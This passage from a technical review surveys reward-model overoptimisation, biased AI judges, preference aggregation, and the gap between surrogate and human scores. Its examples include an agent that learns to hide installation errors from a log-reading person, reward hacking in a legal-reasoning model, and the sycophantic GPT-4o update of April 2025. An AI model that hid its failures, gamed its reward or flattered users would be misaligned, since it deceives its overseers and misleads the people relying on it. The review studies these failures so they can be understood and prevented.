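The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), maximises how often people would prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. The judge estimates this win rate on fresh responses, and human labels correct the estimate. The bound on the loss in win rate is a constant times

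λ + √(v(1/n + 1/N)) + v(1/n + 1/N) + (error in the response model) × (error in the judge)

The first term comes from the KL penalty, and the next two come from sampling error. The last term multiplies the judge's error by the error of the response model, which is the developer's estimate of how likely each human-labelled response was to be generated. Errors of 10% and 20% therefore contribute only 2%, and a perfect response model makes the term zero, whatever the judge's error.

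The theorem assumes that both errors shrink to zero, so it doesn't formally apply to a judge with a fixed bias. It also requires the human-labelled data to cover the responses of the policy being trained, with a limit on the probability ratios. If people never labelled a pair that includes C, neither method can correct the judge's score for C.

### How well did the correction work?

Xia and colleagues compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture of AI and human labels, and with DPO trained on human labels for the whole dataset. In the first three tests, they made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the fourth, a small language model was the AI judge and a larger one stood in for people. The table shows win rates, using the lower sampling temperature where the paper reports two.

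| Test | Before training | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with positive sentiment | n/a | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Random label flips are much easier to correct than systematic bias. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, randomly flipping 40% of the labels reduces that to 56%, but the same response is still ahead. Enough of these noisy labels would therefore reveal the right order without any human labels. A judge that always favours long answers would still get the order wrong when people prefer the shorter one, however many labels it gave.

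In the fourth test, which is more realistic, the correction recovered about 60% of the difference between the mixed and true labels, compared with about 90% in the summary and dialogue tests with random flips. An AI judge or classifier measured the win rates in all four tests, so they do not directly measure human judgement.

The experiments also don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. So the results show that correcting the AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that using the AI labels is better than using the human labels alone.

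### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers often save money by labelling only the most informative pairs. With an AI judge, this can introduce a bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to cooking questions by the same amount. The errors cancel over the full set of pairs, but if the developer selects mostly coding questions, the judge will overrate long answers on average.

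*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when selecting pairs. It models the judge's preference as the human preference plus a bias that depends on known features, such as length, and estimates both together. In the paper's theory, the method decides which pairs the judge labels, and people label a separate sample.

If the better response is also the longer one in every pair, we can't tell from the judge's labels whether it rewards quality or length. When one quality feature and one bias feature have correlation c over the selected pairs, only a fraction 1 − c² of the apparent information about human preferences is usable. At c = 0.9, 1,000 judge labels provide as much of this information as 190 labels from an unbiased judge. The method therefore selects pairs that separate quality from bias, and prioritizes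 errors that would change the trained policy.

Du and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets. Their method reduced the estimated regret of the resulting policy by 29.1% on average, compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when selecting pairs. But the developer has to know which features the bias depends on, or learn them from earlier human labels. Du and colleagues show that getting these features wrong can make their method perform worse than the simpler one.

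### A lower bound for prompts with weak labels

A working paper by a single author, Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many labels a developer needs when feedback is unreliable on some prompts. A share α of prompts is hard, and on these a label favours the better of two actions only slightly more often than a coin flip would. The learner has to decide between two possible worlds, which differ in which action is better on the hard prompts. Labels on the other prompts don't help. With n queries, the worst-case gap is at least

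(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε²

Here ε is how far the label probabilities are from ½, and γ is the average loss from using the policy suited to the wrong world. If α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, bringing the lower bound down to γ/40 takes about 11,500 queries. Making hard prompts ten times rarer multiplies this number by ten, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

The argument is standard. Each label on a hard prompt provides only a little evidence about which world is real, and only a share α of queries reaches a hard prompt. But the paper's proof needs three corrections:

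- As written, the labels favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. This makes the labels identical in both worlds, so no number of them could tell the worlds apart. The formula requires labels that lean towards one fixed action in the first world and away from it in the second.
- The proof counts prompts drawn, not labels bought. A learner that can recognise hard prompts can skip the others, so the factor 1/α applies to the prompts it looks through. In the example, the lower bound is then only about 115 labels.
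- A further theorem, on imperfect detectors of hard prompts, relies on an inequality that fails when the detector has no false alarms.

The first slip describes a case that matters for AI judges, in which a judge's bias produces the same labels whichever response people prefer. More labels from that judge cannot show which response people prefer. With the correction, the labels are weak evidence but not misleading, and the lower bound falls to zero as n grows. This contradicts the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

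Rare prompts also do limited damage. If scores run from 0 to 1, γ can't exceed α, so at α = 0.01 the developer loses at most 0.01 on average from choosing the wrong world. Rare responses are more dangerous because training can make them common, whereas it can't change which prompts users send.

### When does AI feedback improve a model at all?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model can improve by training on its own judgements even if they are biased. To explain this, Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that a language model's internal representations contain more information about human values than its ordinary answers use. In this account, a written set of principles, called a constitution, brings out this information when the model judges responses, and training then carries it over to the answers.

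In Young's model, each prompt-response pair corresponds to a vector h inside the language model. The human score is h·v* plus noise, where v* is a fixed direction. The judge's score is h·v_c, where the constitution determines the direction v_c. Training with KL weight λ adds v_c/λ to the direction that governs the language model's answers.

In Young's two-dimensional illustration, v* is (1, 0) and the base model's direction is (0.1, 0.995), almost unrelated to human values. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the model's direction and v*, and it starts at 0.1. With a good constitution, v_c is (0.95, 0.31), and training at λ = 1 raises the alignment to 0.63. With a bad constitution, v_c is (−0.8, 0.6), and the same training lowers it to −0.40.

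For a strong KL penalty, the improvement in human score is approximately

(1/λ)·Cov_ref(r*, r̂)

AI feedback therefore helps if the judge's scores correlate positively with human scores over the base model's responses. A heavily biased judge can still meet this condition. For example, a preference for length does no harm at first if length is unrelated to quality in those responses.

The approximation fails under harder optimisation. In the running example, the covariance is 0.0198. At λ = 1, the formula predicts that the human score will rise by 0.020, and it rises by 0.019. At λ = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.198, but the score falls by 0.050 because C has become common.

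Young also derives a limit on how good AI feedback can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the human score and the part of it that the representations contain. When the choice is between two responses and all scores are normally distributed, even the best constitution loses (1 − ρ)·σ/√π compared with human judgement, where σ is the standard deviation of human scores and π is the number 3.14. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.056σ. Young says the limit extends to general policies but proves it only for two responses. By the same reasoning, the loss grows with the number of responses to choose from, reaching about 0.15σ for the best of ten.

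This is a minimum loss, so a developer can't use it to conclude that the gap is small. The account also assumes its most important premise, that a constitution about harm produces a direction close to v*. Young offers no new experiments but cites an earlier finding that larger judges led to better-aligned models. That finding fits both the theory and the simpler explanation that larger models make fewer mistakes.

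Young acknowledges that the account doesn't work for qualities that have an ideal amount, such as formality or level of detail. A judge that favours detail improves answers that are too short, but makes them worse once they reach the right length. Labels collected before training would show only the improvement.

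## What do the bounds mean when people disagree or misjudge?

Every bound so far takes the human score r* as given. In practice, developers infer it from recorded judgements, usually comparisons, which may not reflect what people want. People may disagree with one another, see only part of what the model did, or choose for reasons that the fitted score misrepresents. A policy can then have zero gap relative to the recorded judgements and still serve people badly.

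### When people want different things

Suppose each person has a utility for each response, which is a score between 0 and 1, and the developer wants a policy with a high average utility. Each person makes one comparison, and the developer pools the results. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from pooling by the distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. They take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons.

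They also assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities multiplied by a number β, which they call the temperature. A larger β makes choices more reliable. At β = 4.6, a person picks a response they rate at 1 over one they rate at 0 in 99% of comparisons.

At that β, suppose 18.7% of people rate one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else rates that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks its favourite and the majority only slightly prefers the alternatives, so the favourite wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair is evenly matched too. The pooled results are therefore the same whichever response is the favourite, and no method can do better than guess. But the favourite has an average utility of 0.187, and the others have 0.081. With many responses, the distortion is about 2.3.

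In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

The table compares this limit with their upper bound for the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with one reward model for everyone and no KL limit.

| β | Chance of picking a response rated 1 over one rated 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
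|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse because, when β is large, someone with a mild preference picks their preferred response almost as consistently as someone with a strong preference. The comparisons then contain little information about how much people care. They contain more of that information when β is small, but each choice is nearly random, so the developer needs far more comparisons.

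A distortion of D allows a gap of up to 1 − 1/D of the best average utility, or 57% at D = 2.34. Distortion is a ratio, so unlike the gap, it depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Adding the same amount to every utility lowers the distortion but leaves the gap unchanged.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy. The proof uses the fact that a person with utilities u and v picks the first response with a probability of at most

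½ + β·(u/4 − ℓ·v)

Here 1/4 is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Since the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy, its average utility divided by 4 is at least ℓ times the best policy's average utility. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above. This bound holds under any KL constraint, as long as the best policy obeys the same constraint.

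### Does a KL limit make pooling worse?

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF with a KL limit can grow exponentially with β. Their construction relies on a response that people often see in comparisons but that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

In an example where β = 4.6, most people (96.5%) rate a popular answer at 1, a passable one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0. The other 3.5% rate the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are against the popular answer. The niche answer beats it 4.4% of the time, and the passable answer beats it 4.1% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer slightly higher than the passable one, although the niche answer's average utility is 0.035 and the passable answer's is 0.193.

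This does no harm if the policy can give the popular answer. But suppose the reference policy splits its responses evenly between the other two, and the KL limit is log 2, just enough to always give one of them. If the popular answer is too rare to reach within that limit, RLHF picks the niche answer, and the distortion is 5.5. In a similar example at β = 10, the distortion is 500. NLHF would pick the passable answer, because it beats the niche one in 69% of direct comparisons.

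In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that this failure comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards. Let B be a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparisons use the reference policy's own responses, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is at most on the order of β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

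In the three-answer example, the niche answer reaches 90% of the trained policy's output only when the mismatch is extreme, even without clipping. The popular answer's reference probability must be below about 10⁻⁴³. If that probability is one in a million, RLHF uses most of its KL limit to make the popular answer more common. The trained policy's average utility is then 0.16, compared with a best possible 0.21, so the distortion is only about 1.3.

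The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while Oko and colleagues limit it. Developers can control the mismatch by collecting comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. But the distortion of 2.3 in the first example would remain, because the responses there are indistinguishable no matter which ones the developer samples.

Typical populations may also be easier than the worst case. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model that ignored these differences ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average user reward, and modelling the types raised this to 93.9%.

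A model that knows something about who is asking can do better than any policy that treats everyone alike. When half of users want one response and half want another, a policy that ignores the difference has an average utility of ½, while one that can tell the users apart can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

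### When people see only part of what happened

Even a single person with settled preferences can approve of the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can attempt the installation normally, or it can suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't show in the log.

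Suppose that half of all attempts fail. Relative to not trying at all, a visible failure is worth −5 to the person and a hidden one −6. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it didn't try, so they value the outcome at −3. A hidden failure therefore looks 2 points better than a visible one, although it is 1 point worse. Averaged over all attempts, an agent that hides its failures looks 1 point better than one that shows them, but is 0.5 points worse.

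Training directly on this person's judgements teaches the agent to suppress errors. The resulting policy optimises those judgements, so by definition its gap relative to them is zero.

Lang and colleagues prove that such losses always have one of two signatures. Let J be a policy's true average score and J_obs the average score people would give it from what they see. If E⁺ is the average amount by which people overestimate it and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

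J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose π_obs has the highest J_obs but not the highest J, while π* has the highest J but not the highest J_obs. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. People must either overestimate π_obs more than π*, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which the paper calls overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that people's beliefs don't adjust to the policy being trained.

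Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification can occur when people are too suspicious. Suppose an installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should skip it, but the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The person then judges the silent log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. The agent learns to attempt the installation openly, although it will probably fail, because skipping it would look like hiding a failure.

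In the first example, the agent stops hiding errors once the person's suspicion exceeds 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents and found that the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. They also built the person's beliefs into the reward model, which produced the optimal policy in three of four cases, though they put one of those three down to luck. In the remaining case, the judgements could not determine how the person valued a success with error messages suppressed, because such a success looks the same as an ordinary one.

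The problem disappears if people know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about what it does. Their average judgement then equals the true average, however little they see. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but it suggests that what people believe about the agent is important.

### When people value a state for what it leads to

People can also see everything and still choose for reasons that the reward model misrepresents. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them only as a means to health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a reward model can do if it mistakes a means for an end.

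The example has three states. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1/15, and takes the agent to a preparatory state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a reward of 20 and leads back to the ordinary state. An agent that always tries to leave the ordinary state and always moves on to the goal earns the highest possible average, 19/17, or about 1.12 per step.

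Now suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and choose by how much reward they expect from then on. They rightly consider the preparatory state valuable, because the goal is one step away. Relative to the ordinary state, the preparatory state has a value of 16.8 and the goal has a value of 18.9. The standard method for fitting a reward model treats these values as rewards for being in each state.

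| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the learned reward, an agent that stays in the preparatory state forever earns 16.8 per step, while one that keeps returning to the goal earns 2.1, because it spends most of its time in the ordinary state. Training therefore produces an agent that never reaches the goal and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

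The error comes from rewarding the agent at every step for being in a promising state. If the reward were instead the change in value from one state to the next, it would be a form of potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error, because the people are not mistaken and the reward model already predicts the probability of every human choice exactly.

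Even partial confusion of reward with value can keep the agent in the preparatory state. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, this happens once the weight on value exceeds about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed positive weight on value leads to the worst policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent leaves the ordinary state rarely enough.

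The theorems cover only this three-state example, but according to the paper, other tasks are vulnerable if the agent can't return to the rewarding states often and can stay in, or keep returning to, states that are valuable only for what they lead to. In earlier experiments with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Another example in the paper is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and never moves on to the longer periods needed for a cure. A model that gives one reply and then stops can't collect the same reward repeatedly, so the problem mainly concerns agents and long conversations.

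### When people misjudge what the agent can do

The value of a state also depends on what the agent will do next, which people may misjudge. For example, a fast route along a cliff is better than a slow one inland only if the driver is good enough. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study people who compare actions by imagining how the agent will continue.

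Suppose the safe route is worth 0 and the cliff route is worth 1 if the agent succeeds and −1 if it fails. People who expect it to succeed every time will prefer the cliff route. If the trained agent actually fails 60% of the time, that route is worth −0.2 on average, which is 0.2 less than the safe route.

Dandekar and colleagues compare people's beliefs with an ideal set, defined as beliefs that would lead to the best policy training can produce from the available pairs. If a person's estimate of one action's long-run value in one state is off by δ, the trained policy's score is at most

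δ/(1 − γ)

below that of the best policy, where γ is the discount factor. This assumes that people's choices contain no noise, that they compare single steps, and that the agent learns a separate action for each state and obeys every preference.

The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest one as δ, which makes the bound too small. If people overrate a bad action by δ and underrate the best action in the same state by δ, the bad action can look best even when it is almost 2δ worse. The bound then needs to be 2δ/(1 − γ), with the same factor of 2 as when a surrogate is within ε everywhere.

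In a small simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent made random moves and how often the simulated labeller expected it to. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller expected none and 3.47 if the labeller expected 50%. When half the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.36 if the labeller expected that rate and −8.45 if the labeller expected no random moves. Correct expectations led to the highest return at three of the four rates of random moves tested.

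They also tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. There were 138 participants in three equal groups. The first group watched a video of the car driving well, the second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no introductory video. Participants then compared pairs of videos, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. The group that saw the crash favoured caution more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with very high confidence.

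Two datasets can contain different judgements of the same behaviour because the labellers had seen different examples of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative examples of what the current policy does. A developer who showed only its successes would encourage labellers to prefer risks that the agent can't handle.

### What a small gap to recorded judgements guarantees

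Suppose the surrogate is within ε of the recorded judgements for every response, and those judgements are within η of what people actually want. The surrogate is then within ε + η of what people want, so the three-part proof limits the true loss to 2ε + 2η. A better surrogate reduces only the first term. In the installation example, people overrate a hidden failure by 3 points, so η is at least 3 and the bound is at least 6 even with a perfect surrogate.

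A small gap guarantees that people judging in the same way from the same information would score the surrogate-trained policy nearly as high as the policy trained on their judgements, but one policy may still be noticeably better for them than the other. In the first example of pooled comparisons, a reward model fitted to the results gives every response the same score, so the gap between any two policies is zero, even though one may give people more than twice the average utility of the other.

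A surrogate can serve people better by disagreeing with their recorded judgements. Suppose an AI judge in the installation example can detect the suppressed errors and correctly scores a hidden failure at −6, which differs from the person's judgement by 3 points. An agent trained on the judge's scores shows its failures. This agent is 1 point worse than the one that hides them by the person's recorded judgements, so the gap is 1, but it is 0.5 points better by what the person actually wants.

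## Do measured gaps behave as the bounds predict?

Measured gaps usually move in the direction the bounds predict. In most experiments, the true score rises and then falls as optimisation against the surrogate increases, and better surrogates do less harm. But the measured losses grow much more slowly than the worst-case bounds allow. Most of these experiments take the true score from a larger reward model instead of from people.

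### The original experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a small GPT-3 model against each surrogate, using best-of-N and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

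Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. These formulas fitted the improvement in gold score:

- Best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later losses, and both depend on the surrogate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

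The formulas also give the point where the gold score peaks and the point where it falls back to the reference policy's score. For best-of-N, these are d = α/(2β) and d = α/β, and the KL divergence at the second point is four times that at the first. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Halving β doubles the highest gold score that best-of-N can reach and quadruples the KL divergence at which it peaks.

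Larger surrogates had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty raised the surrogate score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

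These curves measure improvement over the reference policy, not the gap. But a policy selected on gold scores cannot get worse as N grows, so each point the best-of-N curve falls from its peak adds at least a point to the gap.

### What the bounds explain

The covariance formula for weak optimisation predicts that optimising a surrogate will raise the gold score at first if the two correlate over the reference policy's responses. The later decline in the gold score fits the coverage bound, in which the possible loss grows as the policy moves away from the reference. A more accurate surrogate has a smaller ε in that bound, which fits the smaller β of larger surrogates.

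The bounds also partly explain why the formulas depend on d. If gold scores have no heavy tail, the inequality Mroueh uses limits improvement to √2·d standard deviations. The reinforcement learning formula exceeds that limit near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold there.

None of the bounds predicts the exact shape of the curve. In the running example, the human score for best-of-N peaks at N = 5 and falls below the reference policy's score at N = 26. By the usual formula for best-of-N's KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, the divergence at N = 26 is 2.8 times that at N = 5, not four times. The human score then levels off near zero, whereas the fitted formula falls without limit.

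*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect surrogate can make the true score rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the surrogate.

As Kwa and colleagues argue, the decline is evidence that the errors aren't just light-tailed noise that is independent of the true score. If the gold scores and the noise were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall as the surrogate score rose. It would rise by a fixed fraction of the surrogate's increase, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). Gao and colleagues think the decline came mostly from responses unlike those in the surrogate's training data, where its scores no longer tracked the gold model's.

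### The gold model is not a person

No person judged the outputs. One of the paper's prompts is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some answers that best-of-N selected using a 12-million-parameter surrogate.

| N | Selected answer | Surrogate score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A sentence about a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
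| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The surrogate clearly overrates the tornado. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the standard answer to the riddle. On this prompt, the gold score recovers at very large N, while a person might see no recovery. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment omits any difference between the labels and what people want.

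### Later experiments

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the surrogates had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

Their theory predicts that this peak should grow with √(log M). With noise-free labels, a curve of that form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest surrogate), because the two are almost linearly related over this range. When random noise changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for that surrogate. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so the benefit of collecting more comparisons shrinks quickly.

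Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the peak, which a developer with only the surrogate couldn't do. They leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

Collecting new labels during training and refitting the surrogate can also reduce the decline. If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from two to three adds only 0.41βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a study with the same pattern, in which retraining slowed the decline but each round helped less. The survey also reports that direct methods such as DPO can start to decline before one pass through the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also studies repeated retraining,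 but its preferences again come from a reward model, this time one with 7 billion parameters.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward, and measures true performance by whether answers are correct. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

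The decline began early, according to measurements on a separate set of 84 questions:

| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The proxy reward rose by 0.262 between the first and last rows, while accuracy fell by 16.7 points. During training, the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed close to zero and was often negative, so the correlation theorem gives no guarantee here.

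The drop in accuracy in the table is larger than a bound seems to allow. For a score between 0 and 1, a policy's average score can differ from the reference's by at most √(KL/2), so the logged KL divergence implies that accuracy at steps 15 and 45 should differ by at most 8 points. The most likely explanation is that the logged figure is an average per token, which is how training software often reports KL divergence, while the bound uses the divergence of the whole response. For a 200-token response, 0.00725 per token adds up to 1.45, which would allow a change of 85 points. Chance may also have contributed, since the drop is only 14 questions. Either way, a developer who put the logged number into the bound would have thought the policy was safe.

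None of these experiments had people rate the policies as optimisation continued, so they don't show how far human approval falls or at what KL divergence it starts to fall. They do show that the rise and fall is common when one model stands in for another, or for a set of correct answers.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

Training a policy on every candidate surrogate is expensive, so developers often choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked responses. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers tend to assume that surrogate accuracy, the reward during training and the quality of the final model improve together, but nobody has proved this.

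Reward models reportedly usually peak at 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out human comparisons. Part of the shortfall is noise in human choices, which even a perfect surrogate can't predict, so raw accuracy doesn't show how many of the disagreements come from errors in the surrogate.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned whether accuracy benchmarks were a good guide to the resulting policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained policies on different reward models and had people vote on the results through a large crowdsourcing platform. They compared these votes with 12 measures of the reward models across 12 domains. This design addresses human approval much more directly than the gold-model experiments do, but it compares finished policies and doesn't trace a decline.

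Later studies report very different correlations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, usually by having them pick the one correct response out of four. *R-Align* (2026) tests AI judges that explain their verdicts, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences.

| Study | Measure of the surrogate | How the policy used it | Correlation with policy performance |
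|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *R-Align* | Score that also checks the judge's reasons, one benchmark | RLHF | 0.95 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Benchmark ranking | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Benchmark ranking | PPO | 0.37 |

Some of the low correlations are weak evidence. On the benchmark where *R-Align* reports a correlation of 0.37, every judge's accuracy was between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect. The two figures from *Personalized RewardBench* are rank correlations, and their exact values are consistent with a ranking of only six models. With six models, about a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.37.

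Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy, or because their training prompts were unlike the ones used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend starting from one's own model and following the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

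For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across various training settings. This may partly explain why the better reward models look alike. If one surrogate's policy peaks and then collapses while another's stays level, comparing only their best checkpoints can hide the difference.

Coverage helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-16 better than it predicts PPO. With best-of-16, no response can become more than 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the surrogate mostly scores ordinary responses. PPO has no such limit, so it can move the policy to responses missing from the benchmark, where the measured accuracy is weak evidence about the surrogate's errors. Razin and colleagues give the same reason for measuring accuracy on the policy's training prompts instead of on a general benchmark.

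Even without a change of distribution, a surrogate that is accurate on small batches can make frequent errors on large ones. In the running example, the surrogate picks the wrong response from a batch only when C is in it. C appears in 3.9% of batches of four, so the surrogate would score about 96% on a test with four responses per question, but C appears in 63% of batches of 100.

An average also gives little weight to the surrogate's weakest area, which optimisation may exploit. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the resulting policy better than average performance does.

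### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as harmfully sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This can happen without any change in either signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer wins once user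 ratings make up more than about 43% of the total weight.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but they hadn't been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, gave positive results, and OpenAI released the update.

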